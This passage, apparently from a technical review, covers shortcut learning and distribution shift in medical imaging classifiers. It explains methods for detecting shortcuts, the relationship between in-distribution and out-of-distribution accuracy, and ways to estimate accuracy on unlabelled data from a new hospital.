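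They call the general problem hidden stratification, in which a diagnosis contains unlabelled subgroups and the average result conceals poor performance in some of them. A spurious feature is only one possible cause. Their hip-fracture model had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of those in one uncommon location. The likely causes were the faint signs of the subtle fractures and the small number of examples from the uncommon location.

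Finding such subgroups by hand takes a lot of expert time, so the researchers also tried an automatic search. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the model's internal features and compared groups with high and low error rates. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the shortcut. But on X-rays of bones and joints, the search failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

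Recent work has concentrated on subgroups that hospital records don't describe. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the categories in developers' records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason why grouping images by a network's internal features can fail. Training tends to make a network discard irrelevant variation, so those features may no longer contain the difference in image quality that caused the errors.

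### When external testing misses a shortcut

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the spurious feature has a different relationship to the disease there. In the earlier pneumonia example, if hospital B used the scanner's tag just as hospital A does, the tag-only rule would pass an external test at hospital B and still fail at a third hospital where the tag is uninformative. Retraining wouldn't reveal the problem at hospital B either, because models that use opacity and models that use the tag would be equally accurate there.

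DeGrave and colleagues found that this could happen with real X-rays. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women tested positive at both sites, for example, a COVID-19 model could use sex as a shortcut, and this would still improve its accuracy in the external test. The differences in patient positioning also carried over between the two datasets.

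They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19 in the lungs. Half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and shortcuts common to both datasets may explain part of the rest. The contribution of these shared shortcuts is less certain than the drop at new hospitals, because showing that a network can recognise sex or positioning doesn't show how much a COVID-19 model gains from them.

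Some shortcuts may exist at nearly every hospital because they reflect ordinary medical practice. For example, Zech and colleagues warn that a model that relies on chest drains could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. A pneumonia model could also learn to associate portable scanners with sicker patients. A model that relies on either shortcut might pass tests at many hospitals and still be of little use to a doctor who needs a diagnosis before deciding on treatment.

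Pohjonen and colleagues point out that a good average score on external data can also hide a group of patients for whom the model always fails. Differences in labelling or disease severity can raise or lower the score even if the model uses no shortcut, so a bad external result can be misleading too. External tests are therefore most informative when testers also divide the results by features such as drains or scanner type, or edit those features directly.

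### Estimating a shortcut's share from internal data

Developers often have no external data to test on. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to estimate the effect of shortcuts using only the original dataset. They assume that reliable signs of disease depend on how the parts of an image are arranged, while differences between scanners also affect the overall mix of light and dark pixels.

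The method has three steps. Developers first train and test a model in the usual way. They then train the same kind of model on images whose pixels they have randomly shuffled, and test it on shuffled images. Shuffling destroys all anatomy but keeps the number of pixels at each brightness, so if this second model beats guessing, it must be using brightness alone. Finally, they subtract its advantage over guessing from the original result:

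estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5.

Ong Ly and colleagues tested the formula on X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings (ECGs), lung sounds and clinical notes with shuffled words and letters. The table shows five of their training datasets. Some estimates differ from the formula's results by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Training dataset | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
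|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 and 0.76 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 and 0.76 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The shortcut's estimated share of performance is the shuffled model's advantage over guessing divided by the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. This share is about 61% for the COVID-19 X-rays (0.30 out of 0.49), 37% for MIMIC-CXR, and 24% for CheXpert.

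Across all the datasets, the internal AUC was on average 0.20 higher than the external AUC, while the corrected estimate was 0.04 lower. The estimate's mean absolute error was about 0.05. The correction helped most where the shortcut was strong. For CheXpert, it made the estimate less accurate, because the internal AUC was already within 0.03 of the external results. For ECGs, it removed almost all of the model's apparent ability, although the model did reasonably well on external data.

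Shuffling can remove too much or too little. It would miss a marker that appears on the left in one class and on the right in the other, because the mix of pixels is the same in both. It can also leave genuine evidence of disease in the image, such as the whiter lungs caused by pneumonia, which the formula would count as a shortcut. Ong Ly and colleagues checked for this by testing the shuffled models on shuffled external data. The average AUC was 0.52, close to chance, so very little of what those models had learned was useful on external data.

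The subtraction also assumes that the ordinary model uses the brightness shortcut as fully as the shuffled model does. The shuffled model has nothing else to learn from, but the ordinary model may rely more on a genuine sign that is easier to detect. The result therefore measures how much the shortcut could contribute. Two ordinary models trained with different seeds might use it to different degrees.

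Combining data from different hospitals did not solve the problem in these experiments. The shuffled AUC was 0.63 for MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.68 after the researchers added the NIH X-rays. A model trained on the combined data had an AUC of 0.85 on internal data but 0.69 on CheXpert. This agrees with Zech's finding that a model can learn to recognise each hospital and adjust its predictions accordingly.

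### Locating a shortcut in an image

Heatmaps remain the most common way to look for a shortcut in an individual image, but they can fail to show whether a model relies on one. Pohjonen and colleagues added an artificial spurious feature to training images and compared two training methods. Networks trained with the first method averaged 75% accuracy on the test images, and those trained with the second averaged 84%, apparently because the first group relied more on the added feature. The heatmaps of the two groups did not differ significantly.

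Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replace the inspection of single heatmaps with a statistical comparison across a whole dataset. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a model uses a known attribute, such as the patient's sex, as a shortcut. It requires three models:

- the diagnostic model under investigation
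- a baseline trained for the same diagnosis on data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are unrelated, or nearly so
- a model trained to recognise the attribute itself.

OSCAR divides every test image into the same set of regions and ranks them by their average importance in each model's heatmap. A model's profile is the median rank of each region across all the images. OSCAR then uses regression to remove whatever the baseline's profile explains from the other two profiles, and correlates what is left. A high correlation means that the diagnostic model gives more weight than the baseline does to the regions that reveal the attribute. The shortcut probably lies in the regions that contribute most to the correlation.

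To test this, Achara and colleagues trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 CheXpert X-rays in which sex matched the diagnosis 99.5% of the time. The correlation was about 0.9 for one architecture and nearly 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. In brain scans with a similar link between sex and Alzheimer's disease, the correlation was 0.89. The results were stable across random seeds, which is consistent with a structural failure. With a link this strong, the best ID predictor would almost certainly use sex.

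The study also shows why finding an attribute inside a model doesn't prove that the model relies on it. A simple classifier trained to recover the patient's sex from the diagnostic model's internal features had an AUC of 0.92 for the model trained on the heavily skewed data and 0.91 for the balanced baseline. The scores were nearly equal even though the baseline did much better on its worst-served group of patients.

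The same distinction matters for foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge image collections and then adapted to many tasks. If a simple classifier can recover the hospital or scanner from the features of a pathology or chest X-ray foundation model, every diagnostic model built on those features could use that signal as a shortcut. Whether a particular diagnostic model does so depends on its own training data, so an audit also has to test that model on data in which the hospital does not predict the disease.

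OSCAR needs a record of the suspected attribute, enough data to train a balanced baseline, and images aligned well enough that each region shows the same part of the body. A correlation between heatmaps is also indirect evidence, and the baseline may itself rely on shortcuts.

Other work measures how much a model depends on everything outside the lungs. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, define framing sensitivity as the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings of the evidence change but the evidence itself does not. Their measure uses a class activation map, a heatmap that adds up the network's final feature maps, each weighted by its contribution to the diagnosis:

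A(u, v) = Σ F(u, v, c) · w(c),

where F(u, v, c) is the strength of feature c at position (u, v) and w(c) is that feature's weight. They compare the positive part of the map with an outline of the lungs and measure how much of it falls outside. They also count how often the diagnosis changes when they rotate the image slightly. As they point out, two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in where their heatmaps are strongest, so the measure could help developers choose between models that an ID test leaves tied.

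A heatmap confined to the lungs doesn't guarantee a sound model, however, because the lungs can contain a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which COVID-19 models still used shortcuts after researchers had removed everything but the lungs from the images. Batchuluun and colleagues used a public COVID-19 dataset that also appears in the pixel-shuffling experiments, where a model reached an AUC of 0.80 from brightness alone. A network trained on those images could use only the lungs and still base much of its diagnosis on differences in lung brightness between sources.

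## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

Before a model goes into use, developers often have labelled data only from the training source, so they can measure only in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Retrained copies of one model with nearly equal ID accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on new data, which suggests that ID accuracy is a poor guide. Comparisons of many different models suggest that it is a better guide than this.

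*Accuracy on the Line* reports a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a synthetic object-pose task, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation held across models that differed in architecture, training settings, amount of training data and training time. It was weaker on Camelyon17 and on some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10.

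### A line on the probit scale

The line in the paper's title appears when researchers plot both accuracies on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 97.7% has a probit of about 2. The scale stretches the range near 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts about 11 times as much as one from 50% to 51%. If Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the claim is that

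Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b,

with the same slope a and intercept b for every model. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, models with ID accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% have OOD accuracies of about 78%, 87% and 97%.

*Accuracy on the Line* offers a candidate explanation based on normally distributed data. Suppose each class of images has normally distributed features, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those means. A linear model with weights w then has an accuracy of

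Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ converts a probit back into an accuracy. If the new hospital's images have the same means but 1.5 times the standard deviation in every direction, every model's probit falls by a factor of 1.5. All models with 90% ID accuracy then have an OOD accuracy of about 80%, whichever features they use.

The linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy fails if the shift affects some features more than others. Suppose one model uses only lung opacity, another uses only the scanner's tag, and both have 90% ID accuracy. If the shift doubles the standard deviation of the tag alone, the tag model's accuracy falls to 74% while the opacity model's stays at 90%.

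Unless models fall exactly on the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, those with equal ID accuracy can differ in OOD accuracy, which leaves room for harmful underspecification. Suppose that a set of models ranges from very weak to very good, so that the OOD accuracies predicted by the line have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that individual models deviate from the line with a standard deviation of 2 points. The line then explains 98% of the variance, but models with the same ID accuracy still differ by these 2-point deviations, which ID accuracy can't predict. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues tested on pixelated images varied by about this much. The two findings are therefore compatible as long as the deviations are small, so the question is how often the deviations are small.

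### The 172 dataset pairs

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested the relationship on a much broader collection of tasks. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. The networks differed in their training settings, the alterations to their training images, whether fine-tuning changed the whole network or only its last layer, and whether training used the full dataset or only 10 or 100 images per class. The researchers used 36 datasets, including Camelyon17, to form 172 pairs of an ID and an OOD dataset with the same labels.

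When they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for each pair, they found four typical patterns:

- **A rising line.** OOD accuracy increases with ID accuracy, as *Accuracy on the Line* describes. This occurred only for some of the pairs.
- **A vertical line.** Models with almost the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, have very different OOD accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues identify this pattern with underspecification.
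- **A flat line near zero.** ID accuracy varies, but every model does very badly on the OOD data.
- **No clear trend.** Both accuracies vary, with hardly any correlation between them.

Wenzel and colleagues found that the ranking of networks by OOD accuracy seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to another. This counts against the explanation that a vertical line only means the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, because the same networks should then do best on every OOD dataset. The finding fits the view that different networks rely on different features, and that each shift penalises different ones.

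They conclude that underspecification alone doesn't explain OOD generalisation. The flat lines support this well, because choosing a different model from the same set would not have improved OOD accuracy. The cases without a trend are more ambiguous. If a task is hard to learn, models may differ both in how well they learned it and in which features they use, so a scattered plot could still reflect underspecification.

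The researchers also tested which measurement best predicts OOD accuracy. They computed rank correlations between OOD accuracy and measurements including calibration, accuracy on artificially corrupted images and resistance to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image, designed to make a model fail). ID accuracy was the best predictor that used only the ID dataset. To see whether the other measurements added information, they fitted a regression of OOD accuracy on ID accuracy and correlated the remaining errors with each one. Most added little. Models that did well on corrupted images also tended to do well on natural OOD data, but ID accuracy explained most of that correlation.

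Accuracy on other OOD datasets predicted a model's accuracy on a new one better than ID accuracy did, and added substantial information beyond it. For example, if a model is trained on photographs and intended for sketches, its accuracy on paintings and clip art could be a better guide than its accuracy on photographs. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain many measurements, gave a similar result. One factor accounted for accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial ID images, while another appeared almost exclusively in the OOD measurements. ID tests therefore miss part of what determines OOD performance, even when they include artificial corruptions.

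The relationship between some secondary measurements and OOD accuracy also varied by task. The calibration measure's correlation with OOD accuracy was strongly positive for one set of wildlife photographs and strongly negative for satellite images. A developer who picked such a measure because it worked on one task could choose the worse model on another.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw higher in-distribution accuracy consistently go with lower out-of-distribution accuracy, so they recommend maximising in-distribution accuracy even where the correlation between the two is weak.

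### Falling lines and how they can disappear

A falling line, where models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data, is easy to produce in theory. In the invented pneumonia example where the tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of hospital A's cases, a model can follow either the opacity or the tag when the two disagree. If it follows the tag in a share q of those cases, its accuracy is (90 + 5q)% at hospital A and (90 − 40q)% at hospital B. Each percentage point gained at hospital A comes with a loss of eight points at hospital B. If the tag matches the diagnosis in only 90% of hospital A's cases, the same models lie on a vertical line, because q no longer affects their accuracy at hospital A.

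The same two hospitals can produce a rising line if the models differ mainly in how well they recognise opacity, since that skill improves accuracy at both. The shape of the plot therefore depends on how the models differ as well as on the data.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the choice of models in earlier studies hid cases where out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy falls as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rises. For their main experiment, they took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different seeds. They then retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). Within nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

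The ID accuracies covered a narrow range, so the researchers also trained classifiers that were deliberately different. They trained 24 last layers at once and added a penalty whenever two of them were sensitive to the same features:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ.

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are two of the classifiers, ∇ gives the direction in feature space that most increases a classifier's output, and the sum covers all pairs of classifiers and all training images. The penalty is large when two of these directions align, and λ sets its weight. The resulting classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies. Among them, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then clearly fell as ID accuracy increased further.

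The researchers then showed how this pattern can vanish. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted those from all ten networks together, which produced a vertical line like the one in Wenzel's study. The pattern vanished because OOD accuracy varies far more between networks than between versions of the same network. For example, if OOD accuracy falls by 3 points within each network as ID accuracy rises by 0.2, but the networks' average OOD accuracies are spread over 15 points, a plot of all the networks together hides the fall within each one. If the plot also leaves out all but the last epoch, it no longer contains the fall.

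Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues criticise the study that introduced the Spawrious benchmark. That study tuned every method for ID accuracy, and all of them reached 98% to 99%. It reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance, but a correlation would be very hard to detect with so little variation in ID accuracy.

Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets, using standard training methods and recording accuracy after every epoch.

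| Dataset | Task and shift | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumour tissue at a new hospital | Falls within nearly every network |
| WildTime-arXiv | Subject of research abstracts from another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird, with the usual backgrounds reversed | Falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, scored on the worst-served group | Clear trade-off after full fine-tuning, minimal if only the last layer is trained |
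| WildTime-Yearbook | Sex of people in school portraits from another period | Mostly rises, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Hospital readmission in another period | Mostly rises |

Some of these results are better evidence about ordinary use than others. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so its reversal is artificial. The CivilComments result concerns the group of comments on which a model does worst, a harsher standard than average accuracy on new data. Camelyon17 and the research abstracts are the most convincing cases because their shifts occurred naturally. The only other medical task, readmission, showed mostly the reverse, and the researchers admit that they can't estimate how common falling lines are.

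Teney and colleagues prove for linear regression that adding a spurious feature can lower the in-distribution loss while raising the out-of-distribution loss, if the feature changes enough between the two settings. They attribute this to misspecification, which is close to what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure.

Their results do not contradict Wenzel's comparison of architectures, but they undermine the advice to pursue ID accuracy without limit. OOD accuracy may rise for most of training and fall near the end. A developer who saves only the final model, or only the version with the best ID score, would not notice the drop.

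### Curved relationships between groups of patients or images

A trade-off can also affect only part of the accuracy range. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied subpopulation shifts, in which the same groups appear in the training and test data but in different proportions. In a typical experiment, 90% of the training images came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the OOD test set contained equal numbers of both. They trained 500 models for each of six datasets, varying the architecture, settings and length of training.

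In three of the datasets, the groups created a spurious correlation. In one of these, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors, so the minority consisted of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In plots of minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the models lay close to a curve that the researchers describe as moon-shaped. Along one part of the curve, models that were better on the majority were consistently worse on the minority, while along another part both accuracies rose together.

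Such a curve can arise if a series of models moves from guessing, to recognising only the background, to recognising the animals. A model that guesses is right half the time on both groups. One that recognises only the background does well on the majority but badly on the minority, so accuracy on the minority falls. It rises again once the models recognise the animals, which works well on both groups.

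ID accuracy can rise even when minority accuracy falls, because the minority makes up only 10% of the ID data. Suppose majority accuracy rises from 90% to 92% while minority accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. ID accuracy then rises from 87% to 87.8%, but accuracy on the balanced OOD set falls from 75% to 71%. The chest-drain shortcut could cause a similar loss in an emergency department.

To test whether the spurious correlation caused the bend, Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training images of birds, planes, horses and cars. The task was to distinguish things that fly from things that stay on land, and the spurious feature was whether the image showed an animal or a vehicle. They strengthened the association between the class and this feature while keeping the number of images, the class balance, and the numbers of animals and vehicles fixed. The curve bent more as the association grew stronger.

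In datasets with a spurious correlation, the plot was still bent on the probit scale. It was a straight line in the three datasets where the minority was merely rare, which agrees with *Accuracy on the Line*. A bend on the probit scale might therefore indicate a shortcut, but a developer needs many models and labelled examples from each group to draw the plot.

Models can mathematically fall off such a curve. For example, a program that picks between two models at random for each image would have accuracies on the straight line between theirs. The trained models nevertheless stayed near the curve, including those trained with three methods designed for distribution shifts. These results concern new proportions of familiar groups. Images from a new hospital may also be unlike any in the training data, and accuracy on familiar and new data may then be less closely related.

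### Label noise can reverse the line

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied models that interpolate their training data, meaning they fit every label, including the wrong ones. A model can't fit a wrong label using a sound feature such as lung opacity, so it must memorise the label using something else in the image, such as nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. This may reduce ID accuracy only slightly, but if those features change at a new hospital, many predictions can change too.

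The first test used handwritten digits whose colour was spuriously correlated with the label. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise, higher in-distribution accuracy was associated with lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

They then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object was spuriously correlated with the region of the world. In one condition, they corrupted each label with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, ID accuracy was negatively correlated with OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean. It was weaker but still positive when the labels were noisy and the networks did not fit them all, for instance because training stopped early.

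Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on OOD error for a linear model. Suppose the model uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, σ how much the shift varies, and C the highest score the model gives to any input. If the scores are small enough relative to the shift, the probability that the shift reverses a positive prediction is at least

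1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

For example, with τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 4, the bound is about 5% when the model uses 10 nuisance features and 96% when it uses 40. Even if each feature has only a small influence, a shift that pushes them all in a harmful direction has a large combined effect.

More training data can raise accuracy on familiar, in-distribution (ID) data while lowering it on new, out-of-distribution (OOD) data. This happened in a simulation with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, where some training labels were wrong. Larger training sets contained more wrong labels in total, and the model used more nuisance features to fit them. When the labels were all correct, OOD accuracy improved as the training set grew.

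Medical labels are often noisy, especially when software extracts them from radiology reports. But a corruption probability of 0.5 is extreme, and the satellite experiment doesn't show how much noise would reverse the line in a medical dataset. In both image datasets, the reversal required a spurious correlation as well as label noise. Teney and colleagues found falling lines without adding any noise, so clean labels don't rule them out.

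### Forecasts from the training process

Two 2026 papers look for measurements that need only ID data but warn of OOD failure better than ID accuracy, which reduces a model's behaviour to one number. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tried to forecast when a network would begin to fail on OOD data. He trained small convolutional networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the training images, a coloured pixel in the corner always revealed the right answer, but the OOD images had no such pixel.

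In many runs, accuracy on the two kinds of image rose together before a lasting gap opened. Monin dated the failure to the first step when the gap exceeded 5 percentage points and then stayed above that for at least 81 of the next 90 steps. Monin used a logistic regression to predict whether the failure would occur within the next 200 steps. Its inputs summarised nine quantities over the previous 100 steps, including the training loss, the size of the gradients, and the network's confidence.

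On a balanced set of examples from new runs, the forecasts were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a forecast based only on training time. Accuracy was 72% and 71% on two further sets of runs. In runs without a failure, about 3% of the forecasts were false alarms. When the regression used only the current values of the nine quantities, the false-alarm rate was 75% to 82%, so including the recent history was essential.

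The forecasts transferred poorly to another type of network. Without retraining, the regression was right 58% of the time on a small fully connected network. A version that used only confidence and entropy (a measure of how uncertain the predictions are) was right 65% of the time. One that used only parameters and gradients was right 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

This experiment is far from a working medical alarm. The networks were tiny and the shortcut was perfect. Monin also needed labelled OOD images to determine when the failures used to fit the regression occurred, and he excluded runs that failed too early. The result shows that the training process can contain a warning of failure, but developers can't yet calibrate an alarm without knowing the shift in advance.

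Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured finished networks instead. Just before its last layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The images of one class form a cloud of points, and the researchers measured the shape of these clouds. Their theory relates the shape to N, the smallest number of dimensions in which the clouds usually remain separable after a random projection:

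N = P · D / (Ψ(1 + R⁻²)).

P is the number of classes. D is a cloud's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which it spreads, and R is its effective radius. Ψ is the utility, which is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than separating them requires.

Lower values of D and Ψ both predicted worse out-of-distribution performance, even though a lower D makes the familiar classes easier to separate. The researchers suggest that networks with low values have specialised in too few features. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, both measures predicted out-of-distribution performance better than in-distribution accuracy did.

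They then examined 20 ImageNet architectures, each with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights always had higher ID accuracy. When both geometric measures predicted that the same set would transfer better, it did in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing by ID accuracy was correct 37% of the time, according to the paper.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the older weights would have been right in about 67% of the 126 comparisons. The measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures in the paper's table. Their whole advantage over always choosing the older weights came from the remaining architecture, Wide ResNet, where they correctly favoured the newer weights on eight of nine datasets.

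"OOD" also has an unusual meaning in these tests. The new datasets contained different classes, and Chou and colleagues trained a new last layer on labelled examples of them, so the tests measured how useful a network's features are for another task. A hospital that installs a finished pneumonia model keeps both the task and the last layer. The paper's test on corrupted versions of the original images, with the same classes, is closer to that situation. In that test, ID accuracy was the best predictor, though it did not always work.

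### What to infer from a high ID score

If a developer knows nothing about the new setting and one model is clearly more accurate on in-distribution data, that model is usually the better choice. In Wenzel's study, the best architecture had an average error of 10.1% on in-distribution data and 36.4% on out-of-distribution data, compared with 14.5% and 44.3% for the worst, although the architectures also differed in how they were pretrained.

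Small differences in ID accuracy, such as half a point, deserve much less weight when choosing between models. Two of Wenzel's architectures had the same average ID error, 12.4%, but OOD errors of 38.4% and 40.6%. Two others had ID errors of 13.4% and 14.0% and the same OOD error. If the training data contain a strong shortcut, the model with the higher ID accuracy may be the one that relies on it more.

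A developer also can't tell from a high score on familiar data how accurate a model will be on new data. Even if the linear relationship between the two accuracies holds, the developer needs its slope and intercept. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, note that the correlation can't be used to estimate OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data, so they use agreement between models.

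The line relates models evaluated on the same ID test set, so it doesn't justify comparing scores from different datasets either. For example, the COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx had a higher internal AUC than the Henry Ford model but did worse on external images.

A modest labelled sample from the new hospital can answer questions about a model's accuracy there that a high ID score cannot. If the model is right for 80 of 100 randomly chosen patients, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 72% to 88%. The sample is large enough to reject a claim of 95% accuracy, but far too small to choose between two models whose accuracies differ by two percentage points.

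## Can a model's outputs reveal its accuracy on unlabelled new data?

A hospital that wants to use a model usually has thousands of its own images but few expert labels for them. An accuracy predictor estimates the model's accuracy from its outputs on these unlabelled images. These predictors often work well when the new images differ only moderately from the training images, but they can fail completely when a model relies on a spurious feature.

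Many accuracy predictors treat the model as a black box, so a hospital can apply them to a commercial product that it can't inspect or retrain. For this reason, *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes using them to test and monitor AI medical devices.

### Three estimates based on confidence

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and its confidence in a prediction is the highest of these. The simplest accuracy predictor is average confidence:

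estimated accuracy at B = average confidence at B.

This assumes that the model's average confidence matches its accuracy at hospital B. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so developers often apply temperature scaling first. This divides the network's raw scores by a constant that they choose on labelled data from hospital A, so that confidence matches accuracy there. Confidence may still not match accuracy at hospital B.

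Difference of confidences starts from the known accuracy at hospital A and subtracts the fall in confidence:

estimated accuracy at B = accuracy at A − (average confidence at A − average confidence at B).

The model can be overconfident here, as long as it is overconfident by the same amount at both hospitals.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a third method, average thresholded confidence. It has three steps:

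1. Give each image a score s(x) that is high when the model is confident. This can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy, Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of label j.
2. On labelled validation images from hospital A, find the threshold t at which the share of images with s(x) > t equals the model's accuracy.
3. Estimate the accuracy at hospital B as the share of its images with s(x) > t.

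The method assumes that the threshold from hospital A also works for hospital B. The number of images above the threshold has to match the number the model gets right, but they don't have to be the same images.

For example, suppose a model has 85% accuracy and 92% average confidence at hospital A, and its average confidence falls to 84% at hospital B. The average confidence method estimates accuracy at hospital B as 84%. Difference of confidences subtracts the 8-point fall in confidence from the 85% accuracy at hospital A, which gives 77%. If the model's confidence is above 0.8 for 85% of hospital A's images but 70% of hospital B's, thresholded confidence gives 70%.

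Garg and colleagues compared the methods on photographs, satellite images and text. For some of the image tasks, the table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. All figures are for a DenseNet-121 network after temperature scaling, and thresholded confidence uses negative entropy.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
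|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence did best in every row, but its error was much larger on new subgroups. In that test, the categories stayed the same but the images showed kinds of animal missing from the training data. A hospital could face a similar problem if its patients have a form of a disease that was absent from the training hospital's data.

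### Agreement on the line

Agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction, can also be measured without labels. The simplest method trains a second copy of the model with a different random seed and uses the agreement between the two copies as the estimate of accuracy. Like average confidence, this estimate depends on calibration on the new data, in this case the calibration of the retrained models as a group.

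Baek and colleagues estimate the line relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data, using how often two models make the same prediction. For pairs drawn from hundreds of neural networks, they plotted agreement on OOD data against agreement on ID data, both on the probit scale. When the accuracies lay close to a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On satellite images, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement, and the intercepts were −0.163 and −0.121.

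The simpler version of their method, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Collect several networks and measure the accuracy of each on labelled data from hospital A.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement at hospital A and at hospital B.
3. Fit a line to the agreements, Φ⁻¹(agreement at B) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(agreement at A) + b.
4. Estimate each network's accuracy at hospital B as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy at A) + b).

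ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two networks with equal accuracy at hospital A. A second version, ALine-D, can separate them because it also uses each pair's own agreement at hospital B. If zᵢ is the probit of network i's unknown accuracy at B, and uᵢ is the probit of its known accuracy at A, each pair supplies one equation:

(z₁ + z₂)/2 = Φ⁻¹(agreement at B) + a · [(u₁ + u₂)/2 − Φ⁻¹(agreement at A)].

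With three or more networks there are enough equations to solve for every zᵢ by regression.

The method assumes that accuracies and agreements follow the same line. Developers can partly check this without labels by seeing whether the agreements form a line. In Baek's experiments, when agreements were weakly correlated, accuracies were too, so a scattered plot of agreements was a sign that the estimates were unreliable. The confidence-based methods have no comparable check.

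ALine-D's mean absolute error was 2.1 points or less on seven of the eight datasets where the linear relationship held. On the eighth, a reproduction of CIFAR-10, it was 3.9 points. Thresholded confidence was slightly better on two of the eight, but its estimates tended to be poor for models with low OOD accuracy. ALine-D doesn't require a large collection of separately trained networks. When Baek and colleagues used only versions of one network saved during training, the errors were 2.2 points on one CIFAR-10 reproduction and 3.6 points on an ImageNet reproduction.

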